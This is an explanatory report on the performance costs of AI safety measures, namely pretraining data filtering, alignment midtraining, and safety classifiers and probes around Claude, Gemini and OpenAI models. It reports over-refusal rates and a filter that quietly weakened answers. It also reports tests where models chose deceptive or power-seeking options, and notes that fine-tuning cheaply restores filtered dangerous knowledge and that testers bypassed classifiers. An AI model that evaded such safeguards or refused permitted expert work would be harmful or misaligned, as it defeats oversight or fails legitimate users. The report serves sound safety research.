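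Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a wider target, removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The most accurate of the researchers' six classifiers was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model. When they added Sonnet as a second check, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that the classifiers' test set was misleading, because language models had written its documents and real pretraining text looks different.

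With the smaller classifier alone, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's lead:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 33\%$$

Filtering at the chosen threshold caused no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores went up at some thresholds and down at others. Anthropic described the model only as medium-sized and did not publish the share of text removed or the cost of filtering. The bigger limitation is that the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing on the dangerous subjects, so the experiment can't show what filtering would do to a model with expert knowledge.

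### Losses in neighboring science

Anthropic found that an overly aggressive filter does most of its harm in chemistry and biology. A more precise filter might limit the damage by removing individual passages instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to preserve. They used a classifier to identify individual medical tokens, then either excluded those tokens from the training loss or replaced them with a placeholder.

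When both methods removed the same amount of medical ability, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did. It still lowered biology scores slightly, but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. The placeholder method was especially effective in the largest model (1.8 billion parameters). An unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the computation to match that model's medical performance, and about 1/30 to match the performance of the document-filtered model. Both methods were more effective in larger models.

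Filtering viral proteins out of the training data of specialized biology models mainly limits how well they predict the behavior of viral proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) applied this filter to models that learn patterns in protein sequences. They compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. Increasing model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the rank correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without the filter and by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

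A researcher working on human enzymes would therefore lose almost nothing, while a vaccine designer would lose much of the benefit of a larger model. Most of the performance loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. A more accurate classifier would not help, because this knowledge is dual-use. The problem may be worse in computer security, where attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the effect of filtering on such closely linked skills as an open question.

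Filtering can also replace a refusal with a confident wrong answer, which users may find harder to notice. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Developers can still train a filtered model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering seems to leave a model able to recognize the missing subject but not to distinguish well between its branches, so the model would struggle to refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

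### What a filter cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. An agent that can search the web might therefore find what its training left out. The researchers point out, though, that a person with the same search tool could also read the material directly.

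Filtered models can still use dangerous material supplied in the prompt, which could reduce how much filtering hinders legitimate scientists. A company that runs its own model could let vetted users connect it to a database of restricted papers and give everyone else only the filtered model. To stop the model from using such material at all, O'Brien and colleagues tried circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text. It worked until they both fine-tuned the model on dangerous material and put an abstract in the prompt, a combination that defeated every defense they tested.

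Anyone who can download a model's weights can teach it the subject that was filtered out. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps can undo most safety training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for a successful attack would still cost less than $100. Suitable text could cost more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

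The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering is more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because detailed scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. Models trained on some toxic text can even be easier to train out of toxicity later, perhaps because they recognize it better.

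### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Researchers have tried to change models' behavior by adding text to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model behaves more like the AI systems described in the text it is trained on. The study mainly concerned deception and attempts to gain power, not requests for help building weapons. The researchers used language models to generate millions of articles, stories and research papers in which an AI system faces a temptation and makes the right choice. These made up about 1% of the text in both pretraining and midtraining.

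In the test, 6.9-billion-parameter models chose between a good and a bad option in several thousand situations. The baseline model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the 45% rate to 31%.

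The difference persisted after later training. All the models went through the same fine-tuning and DPO, both of which included safety examples. Afterward, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained earlier on text about well-behaved AI.

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it. These are the general scores after post-training.

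| Test | No added documents | Added throughout | Added in midtraining | Added in a final extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| ARC-Easy, school science | 85% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 66% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 62% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| Average of seven tests | 49% | 45% | 47% | 47% |

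Tice and colleagues report an average loss of 2 to 4 points, which they call a "minimal safety tax", but some drops were larger. Scores fell by 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA when the team added documents throughout training, and by 6 points on MMLU when it added them late. The safety content may not account for all of this. Earlier researchers had tuned the original mix of web text to do well on several of these tests, so almost any addition might lower the scores. The order of the documents also changed in one version, and the team lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

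### Whether the lessons last in stronger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same idea on a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount of text about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then gave all three the same training in mathematics, programming and other reasoning, with no safety training.

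The copies did not differ significantly on GPQA or in competitive programming, so OpenAI found no measurable loss of capability. But the safety benefit faded. The copy trained on good examples did best on Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions. In most of the chat tests, which were more realistic, it did about as well as the copy trained on bad examples, and both matched or beat the third copy. In tests where the model acted as an agent, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI failures, whether or not the AI in the story gives in, may help a model learn good behavior later.

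Other researchers have used documents that explain a set of rules. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can lead two models to adopt different values from identical fine-tuning. But the effect can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models of up to 110 billion parameters to assign ships to trade routes. After training on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time when it conflicted with profit. The fine-tuning examples were equally consistent with following the charter and seeking profit. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that clearly favored profit, the rate fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

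The charter also had two rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Midtraining on text about these rules raised the largest model's compliance with them from 19% to 53%, still well below its near-perfect compliance with the demonstrated rules. Midtraining on descriptions of good conduct therefore seems to work best as a supplement to later safety training.

### Practicing safety and reasoning together

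Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, used worked examples of how to handle a request instead of stories. They started from 185,000 prompts, about a quarter of them unsafe. For each prompt, whether a mathematics problem or a request to steal a password, the base model wrote a short document covering the goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond, followed by its reasoning and an answer. Another model filtered out poor examples, and the researchers then trained the base model on about 200 million tokens of the remaining examples before any fine-tuning.

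The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples. The examples were either an equal mix of safety and general prompts or general prompts only.

| Training before and during fine-tuning | Successful attacks, mixed examples | General ability, mixed examples | Successful attacks, general only | General ability, general only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, model's own reasoning | 10.8% | 65.6% | 13.6% | 59.4% |
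| No midtraining, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 22.8% | 68.1% | 29.1% | 67.8% |
| Tice and colleagues' documents | 7.3% | 73.7% | 14.5% | 73.3% |
| Safety mid-training | 5.5% | 74.9% | 7.6% | 74.9% |

Here the safer model is also more capable, but its midtraining consisted mostly of general problems, and that extra practice could hide a loss caused by the safety prompts. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the midtrained model showed no gain in general ability over the stronger baseline. With mixed examples, the model fine-tuned on Claude's reasoning scored 78.3% and the midtrained model scored 78.1%.

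A fairer baseline would be a model midtrained on the same amount of text with only general prompts. Zhao and colleagues included such a model when they tested different mixtures, and it remained easy to attack. When they used only unsafe prompts, no attacks succeeded, but over-refusal rose sharply and general ability fell. They judged a mixture with a quarter unsafe prompts to be the best balance.

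The clearest advantage of the method is that later training erases less of the model's safe behavior. Reinforcement learning on general tasks reduced the 4B model's safety score by 13.2 points more than training that also rewarded safety. For the midtrained version, the difference was only 1.4 points. A company that adapts a public model to its own work often has little safety data, so it would benefit from a starting model that keeps its safe behavior. But these experiments only cover models of up to 8 billion parameters, and frontier models go through far more reinforcement learning.

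### Paying for a change of mind

Only a developer that pretrains its own model can filter the pretraining text. If it later wants a different filtering threshold or decides that another subject is dangerous, it has to filter and train again. One training run in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $63,000 at $4 per chip-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues use, and a frontier model costs far more. A company that builds on someone else's model has to accept the original developer's filtering or add the missing knowledge itself.

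Safety fine-tuning at the end is much easier to revise. It can weaken reasoning, but a developer who dislikes the result can return to the saved weights and try another thousand examples. Adding documents late in training falls between these extremes. Tice and colleagues' extra stage used 1 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the rest of the base model's training. If chip-hours are proportional to tokens, the stage takes about 36 chip-hours, while the whole run takes about 20,000. Anyone with the base model's weights can add this stage, but they must then repeat all the post-training.

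A developer can also reverse a filter's effect by training the model on the missing subject later. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's general ability to predict viral protein sequences with $47 to $79 of computing. In a smaller model, this training made predictions for other proteins slightly worse. A company that keeps its weights private could offer the restored version to approved laboratories.

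Maiwald and colleagues also describe methods that avoid the second round of training. During pretraining, these methods steer dangerous knowledge into a small set of weights that the developer can later delete. One training run then produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

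## Filters placed around an unchanged model

A developer can offer a complete model to trusted users and a safer one to everyone else without training two models, by leaving the weights unchanged and putting safety classifiers around the model. One classifier checks the request before the model answers. Another checks the reply as the model writes it and stops the text if it becomes dangerous. If either classifier flags a problem, the system blocks the exchange or switches to a fallback.

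Since the model keeps all its skills, the safety tax consists of refused harmless requests, extra computation and sometimes delay.

### Redwood's filter for stories

An early experiment suggested that even a very strict filter need not make a model's writing worse. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research put a filter on a small model that continued fan fiction. The model read three sentences and wrote a fourth. A classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence injured a character. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times.

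To set the threshold, the team had contractors compare pairs of unfiltered sentences written for the same prompt and choose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. The team could then work out how often readers would prefer filtered text to unfiltered text at any given threshold, based on which of these sentences the classifier would have rejected. A rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality. The team chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%. At that threshold, the system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury.

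A direct test on 5,000 prompts confirmed the estimate. Raters preferred the filtered sentence 49.2 to 49.6% of the time, depending on the classifier version, with a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The true loss is therefore probably between 0 and 1.5 points.

This loss is surprisingly small given that the classifiers wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. A false alarm did little damage because a story can continue in many ways and the system could try again. But someone who asks for the boiling point of a solvent needs one specific answer, and generating another reply won't help if the classifier flags the whole subject. Ziegler and colleagues caution that their result may not hold even for other kinds of open-ended writing.

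The system discarded 50 to 60% of the sentences it generated, so it wrote 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one it kept. In Leike's unit, the retries were a tax of 100 to 150% on computation, not counting the classifier itself.

### Training classifiers from a written list

Anthropic's filters for chatbots start from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one for chemical weapons. It forbids content on acquiring, producing and using certain toxic chemicals, and allows topics such as school chemistry, common medicines, batteries and cooking. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

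A helpful-only model writes requests and replies for every category on the list. The team removes accidental refusals, then paraphrases and translates the examples and disguises some of them in ways that users have tried. It trains the classifiers on these examples and a separate pool of harmless requests. Including the allowed categories improved the detection of harmful requests by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that can distinguish harmless chemistry from harmful chemistry can use a stricter threshold without raising more false alarms.

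After each token, the reply classifier scores how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the reply. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it instead of waiting for a check at the end. But the system cannot reverse a stop, so one brief spike in the score ends a reply that might have turned out to be harmless. To discourage such spikes, the classifier's training objective in the later part of training is increasingly based on its highest score so far in the reply.

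An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then lengthened the allowed list, added training data and replaced the classifiers with smaller ones based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also reset the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible within fixed limits on false alarms. These limits included a rise in refusals of 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench.

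The improved system refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations than the model alone, or about 19 more in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The figure applies only to the filter for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with a broader list that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%.

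The other widely quoted figure, 23.7% more computation, is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices for reading and writing tokens. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and replies averaged 607. The classifier for requests therefore read about 32 times as much text as the classifier for replies and accounted for nearly all the overhead. The percentage would be lower for a service with short questions and long answers, because a model needs more computation to write a token than a classifier needs to read it.

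### A cheap check before an expensive one

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that checks each reply together with the request, since some replies look harmless without their context. This was more accurate but needed 50% more computation. To reduce computation, they had a smaller classifier check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the stronger classifier. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users because its flags trigger a second check, not a refusal.

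In the final version, a linear probe takes the place of the smaller classifier. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it reads or writes, and normally discards them afterwards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot a_t+b)$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the total into a probability of harm. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

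A probe this simple could easily react to a single alarming word, so the team averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time during training. The labels applied to whole exchanges, although a harmful exchange may open with an ordinary greeting. The team therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. This weighting lets the probe give the greeting a low score without a penalty, and it heavily penalises a high score in a harmless exchange.

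When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with almost equal weight. Anthropic tested this in a shadow deployment throughout December 2025, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. In live use, more than 99% of the exchanges sent to the classifier would therefore have continued as normal.

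Anthropic's filters blocked the great majority of attempts to bypass them, but testers found weaknesses in every version. Redwood Research later judged that its own filter was much less reliable than it had wanted.

### What two stages save

If the first check costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *f* of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C=c_1+f\,c_2$$

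Let the strong classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The small classifier in the two-stage system cost about a third as much.

| Design | First check | Share passed on | Average cost | Cost for a million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier reads everything | none | – | 1.00 | 1,000,000 |
| Small classifier first | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 | 433,000 |
| Probe first | almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 | 55,000 |

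With the small classifier, the first check accounts for 77% of the total compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on fewer exchanges could not bring the total below 0.33, so to save much more, the team needed a first check that used less compute. Using the probe for that check cuts the total by a further factor of about eight, which also matches the reported saving.

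The complete system used about a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier that had replaced the first pair. Only part of this reduction came from screening in stages, since a newer model for the strong classifier and more efficient software by themselves cut computation to a third.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the figure of about 1% extra computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The paper instead reports only that the overhead is 3.5% of the previous generation's. Since the earlier overhead was 23.7%, the new one would be about 0.8%, which is consistent with the 1% figure, although the two accounts refer to different guarded models. The percentage depends on the guarded model because the same classifier adds proportionally more computation to a small model than to a large one.

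The improvement in refusals is less clear than the saving in computation. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but in the paper it is the share of all production queries that the system flagged. Some of those may have been harmful, in which case the rate on harmless queries is slightly lower. The 87% figure also overstates the new design's effect, because the team's recalibrated version of the old design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%, less than the final design. In separate tests, the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. The final design may therefore save computation but refuse slightly more queries.

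### Who receives the refusals

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests a day and refuses 0.05% of them, or 500. How much these refusals matter depends on how they are distributed. The table shows three possibilities for a person who sends 20 requests a day.

| Who receives the 500 refusals | Requests a day from this group | Share refused | Refusals for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
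| All users equally | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | One every 100 days |
| Chemists and biologists | 20,000 | 2.5% | One every two days |
| Toxicologists | 2,000 | 25% | Five a day |

The average rate is 0.05% in every row, but the toxicologists in the last one would probably look for another supplier.

Real filters do concentrate their mistakes in this way. On 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The additional 3.4% is about nine times the increase they found on general traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA, so people asking expert questions would be most affected. The team attributes this to the classifiers' limited ability in advanced chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while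 catching the same share of attacks, which suggests that the problem should shrink as classifiers improve.

A developer may also choose to concentrate a filter's false alarms in one field. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to filter requests to carry out cyberattacks. The team set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. A one-point rise in false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as a 25-point rise on security questions. The team reasoned that real attacks are very rare, so a filter should almost never flag ordinary prompts, but that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable.

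The results show the same imbalance. The first three filters in the table are Gemini models that judge each prompt from written instructions, and the last is the probe the team selected for further tests.

| Filter | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% |
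| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |

The security prompts were meant to resemble attacks, so a security engineer would see fewer false alarms in everyday work. The Gemini models had no adjustable threshold, yet their mistakes were concentrated in the same area, so the weighting can be only part of the explanation. Another part is probably the close similarity between the questions attackers and defenders ask.

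Better training examples may reduce the number of harmless requests that classifiers wrongly flag. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, adapts Anthropic's method to a pair of open-weight classifiers that check requests. For every harmful subcategory, the training data includes harmless examples with the same subject and vocabulary but a different purpose, such as defence or teaching. The larger classifier wrongly flagged an average of 3.5% of harmless prompts across seven public benchmarks. This rate is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, which was measured on everyday traffic, because benchmarks contain far more borderline prompts.

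### Google's and OpenAI's costs

Kramár and colleagues estimate that using an equally capable second model to check every exchange could double the cost of the service. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. They also tested a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases, both safe and harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the uncertain ones. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Unlike Anthropic's system, it can refuse a request based on the probe's result alone.

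These figures exclude the cost of developing the probes. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and including prompts that long in the probes' training data made training 22 times as expensive. The team instead designed probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Google now uses probes based on this research in public versions of Gemini.

OpenAI also screens in stages. In subjects such as biology, small and fast classifiers find the relevant content, and a model called Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed written policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, this reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computation in some launches. Expressed in the same way as Anthropic's overhead, 16% of the total is about 19% on top of everything else:

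$$\frac{16}{100-16}\approx 19\%$$

That figure is close to the 23.7% for Anthropic's first system and far above the 1% for its second. The comparison is rough, because the figure is the top of OpenAI's range and Safety Reasoner also checks generated images and video. The extra reasoning does not always make the verdicts more accurate. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers the open-weight models based on the same approach, says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

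Reasoning about a policy also takes time. Smaller classifiers add much less delay. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) describe a chip for small models that their company, Exstill, has designed but not yet built. They estimate that it would return a safety verdict within a millisecond, 38 to 39 times faster than Nvidia's B300. This implies a delay of up to about 40 milliseconds on the B300, which a person waiting for a chat reply would hardly notice. An agent that paused that long before each of 1,000 actions would wait 40 seconds in total.

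## The same model with and without filters: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic offers one model in two forms, and comparing them shows how much a developer's filters reduce performance on real tasks. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has extra filters for high-risk subjects. Claude Mythos has the same weights but fewer filters, and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, followed by version 5.1 on September 1 and version 5.2 on November 9.

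### What sets off the filters

Fable 5's additional classifiers look for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Anthropic describes the AI development filter as narrow, aimed at work such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips.

At first, that filter made Fable less helpful on flagged requests without notifying the user. After an outcry, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had "made the wrong tradeoff", and the company began sending these requests visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. A hidden filter also makes measurements of the model unreliable, because customers and benchmark teams can't tell a filtered answer from a poor one.

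When Anthropic's apps pass a flagged request to an Opus model, the user sees which model answered. If the API blocks a flagged request, it returns a category for the refusal, and the developer can send the request to another model or turn on automatic fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most apps with Fable 5.2 send flagged security requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, but API customers still have to set up the fallback themselves.

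The security filter is meant to separate work that mostly helps defenders from work that mostly helps attackers. It lets Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled binaries, the finished programs that users run. Anthropic reasons that a defender usually has the source code and an attacker often doesn't. The rule is easy to apply, but it blocks defenders who need to examine a supplier's program or malware.

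A score for "Fable" depends on the month as well as the model, because Anthropic has both tightened and loosened the filters since launch. Anthropic initially expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. When Fable 5 returned in July after an interruption in access, it had a new security classifier that Anthropic said would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. In August, the company loosened the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing, mainly on everyday matters such as lab results and symptoms. Anthropic also counted about 60% fewer false alarms from the security filter with Fable 5.1.

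### The paired scores

Anthropic has published few scores for both forms of the model on the same test. Most come from Terminal-Bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent uses a computer's command line to do tasks.

| Test | Model version | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |
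| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 5.2 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 |

When flagged work goes to a fallback model, the expected gap is

$$\text{gap}=f\,(m-o)$$

Here *f* is the share of trials that the filters divert, *m* is Mythos's success rate on those trials, and *o* is the fallback model's success rate on them. The filters can therefore divert many trials with little loss in performance if the fallback is nearly as good as Mythos, or divert few trials with a large loss if the fallback is much worse.

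On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the filters diverted 20.9% of Fable 5's 445 trials, or 93 of them. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole test. If the diverted trials had been typical, and Opus had done as well on them as it did on average, Fable's score would have been

$$0.791\times 88+0.209\times 82.7\approx 86.9\%$$

Its actual score was 84.3%, which is 2.6 points, or about 12 successful trials, short. Chance could explain the shortfall, because its 95% margin of error would be about 4 points if the trials were independent.

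If the shortfall is real, Opus must have been unusually weak on the diverted trials. The formula gives a difference of 17.7 points between Mythos and Opus on those trials, compared with 5.3 points on the whole test. Harder tasks could produce this difference, but only if Mythos can solve them and Opus can't. Tasks that neither model can solve would narrow it. The hand-over could also be the cause, because a filter can fire in the middle of a task and leave Opus to continue from another model's plan and half-edited files. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by giving Opus the same 93 trials from the beginning. If Opus did much better, the hand-over would explain the shortfall.

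### A five-point gap on technical work

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and emphasizes subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and the performance of graphics chips. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to a security filter that fires on work unrelated to security. That is probably right for most of the affected tasks, but Anthropic lists these subjects only as an emphasis, so a few of the 66 tasks could still involve security.

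A launch-page footnote quoted by paddo attributes the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". Anthropic apparently ran the test with older filters than the ones it released, so customers may lose fewer than five points.

The gap is only slightly larger than the margin of error. Anthropic ran each task 10 times with Mythos 5.1 and 15 times with Fable 5.1, and reports standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% margin of just under 5 points. But both models attempted the same tasks, and repeated attempts at one task tend to have the same result, so the margin for these particular tasks is probably smaller. The gap is less certain for technical work in general, because a different set of 66 tasks might have triggered the filter twice as often or hardly at all.

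The three-point gap for version 5 is weaker evidence, because a change of test set-up can evidently move the score by almost as much. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 44.5%, only half a point below Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.

The 0.7-point gap for version 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, is too small to distinguish from zero. In September, the standard errors on this test were 3.5 to 4.5 points. If every diverted task went to Opus 5, which scored 29.0%, the gap would mean that the filters diverted only about 1.5% of trials, but with errors this large the true share could easily be higher.

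Scores on this test also show that a needless fallback lowers performance more with each new version unless Anthropic also upgrades the fallback model. Fable 5 scored 24.7%, so a user whose task went to Opus 5 instead would have lost nothing on average. Mythos 5.2 scored 46 points higher than Opus 5. Using Opus 5.5, which scored 58.7%, as the fallback would cut the difference to about 17 points.

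### Where Anthropic gives only one score

The largest gaps are in the subjects that the filters are meant to block, so they are a sign that the filters work as intended. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired so consistently on tests of hacking ability that Anthropic considers its performance nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, its fallback for security, and doesn't report separate results. In a test that asks for working attacks on a version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials. Opus 5, which is newer than Fable's fallback, succeeded in 131.

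Protein design is a harder case, because medical researchers need it too. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, but gives no score for Fable 5.2. A drug developer deciding whether to apply for Mythos would want to compare the two models on this task.

Anthropic's September summary lists one score, 81.2%, for both forms of version 5.1 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software repairs. The more detailed account attributes that score to Fable, so the shared entry doesn't measure any gap between the two forms on ordinary programming. Any gap is probably small, since Anthropic found at the June launch that the two forms performed similarly wherever the filters did not fire.

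Scoring rules complicate other comparisons. On OSWorld 2.0, which gives an agent 108 long tasks on a computer desktop, Anthropic scored Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 zero on any task that triggered the filters. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, it did the same for Fable 5 but let fallback models finish flagged tasks for Fable 5.1. The score rose from 17.1% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1. Some of that rise could come from the new handling of flagged tasks rather than from a better model or a more precise filter.

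### Rare flags in long tasks

Even a low rate of false alarms is noticeable when models work as agents. In one experiment, Anthropic had teams of Fable 5.1 agents rebuild programs from compiled copies and documentation. Opus 5 completed fewer than 1% of turns, but it completed at least one turn in 72% of runs.

These two figures are compatible because a long run gives the filter many chances to fire. If each turn has a 1% chance of a flag, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in *n* turns is

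$$1-0.99^{n}$$

The chance of at least one flag reaches 72% at about 127 turns, and the agents in this experiment could take far more turns than that. With automatic fallback, a flagged agent loses some quality on one turn and continues. The API's default setting instead blocks the request, which can stop the whole task unless the developer has planned for it. A company that runs agents overnight would therefore care more about the share of tasks with any flag than about the share of turns flagged.

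### Tests by outsiders

When Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought it had become less capable. According to paddo, the testing group BridgeBench took about a day to trace the problem to a change in the filter. The model's weights were the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, scored Fable in two ways on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. Fable scored 93.18% when a fallback model answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. The difference is 37.6 points, or about 74 of the 198 questions. The filters must have blocked at least that many, since blocked questions that the fallback model got wrong don't add to the difference.

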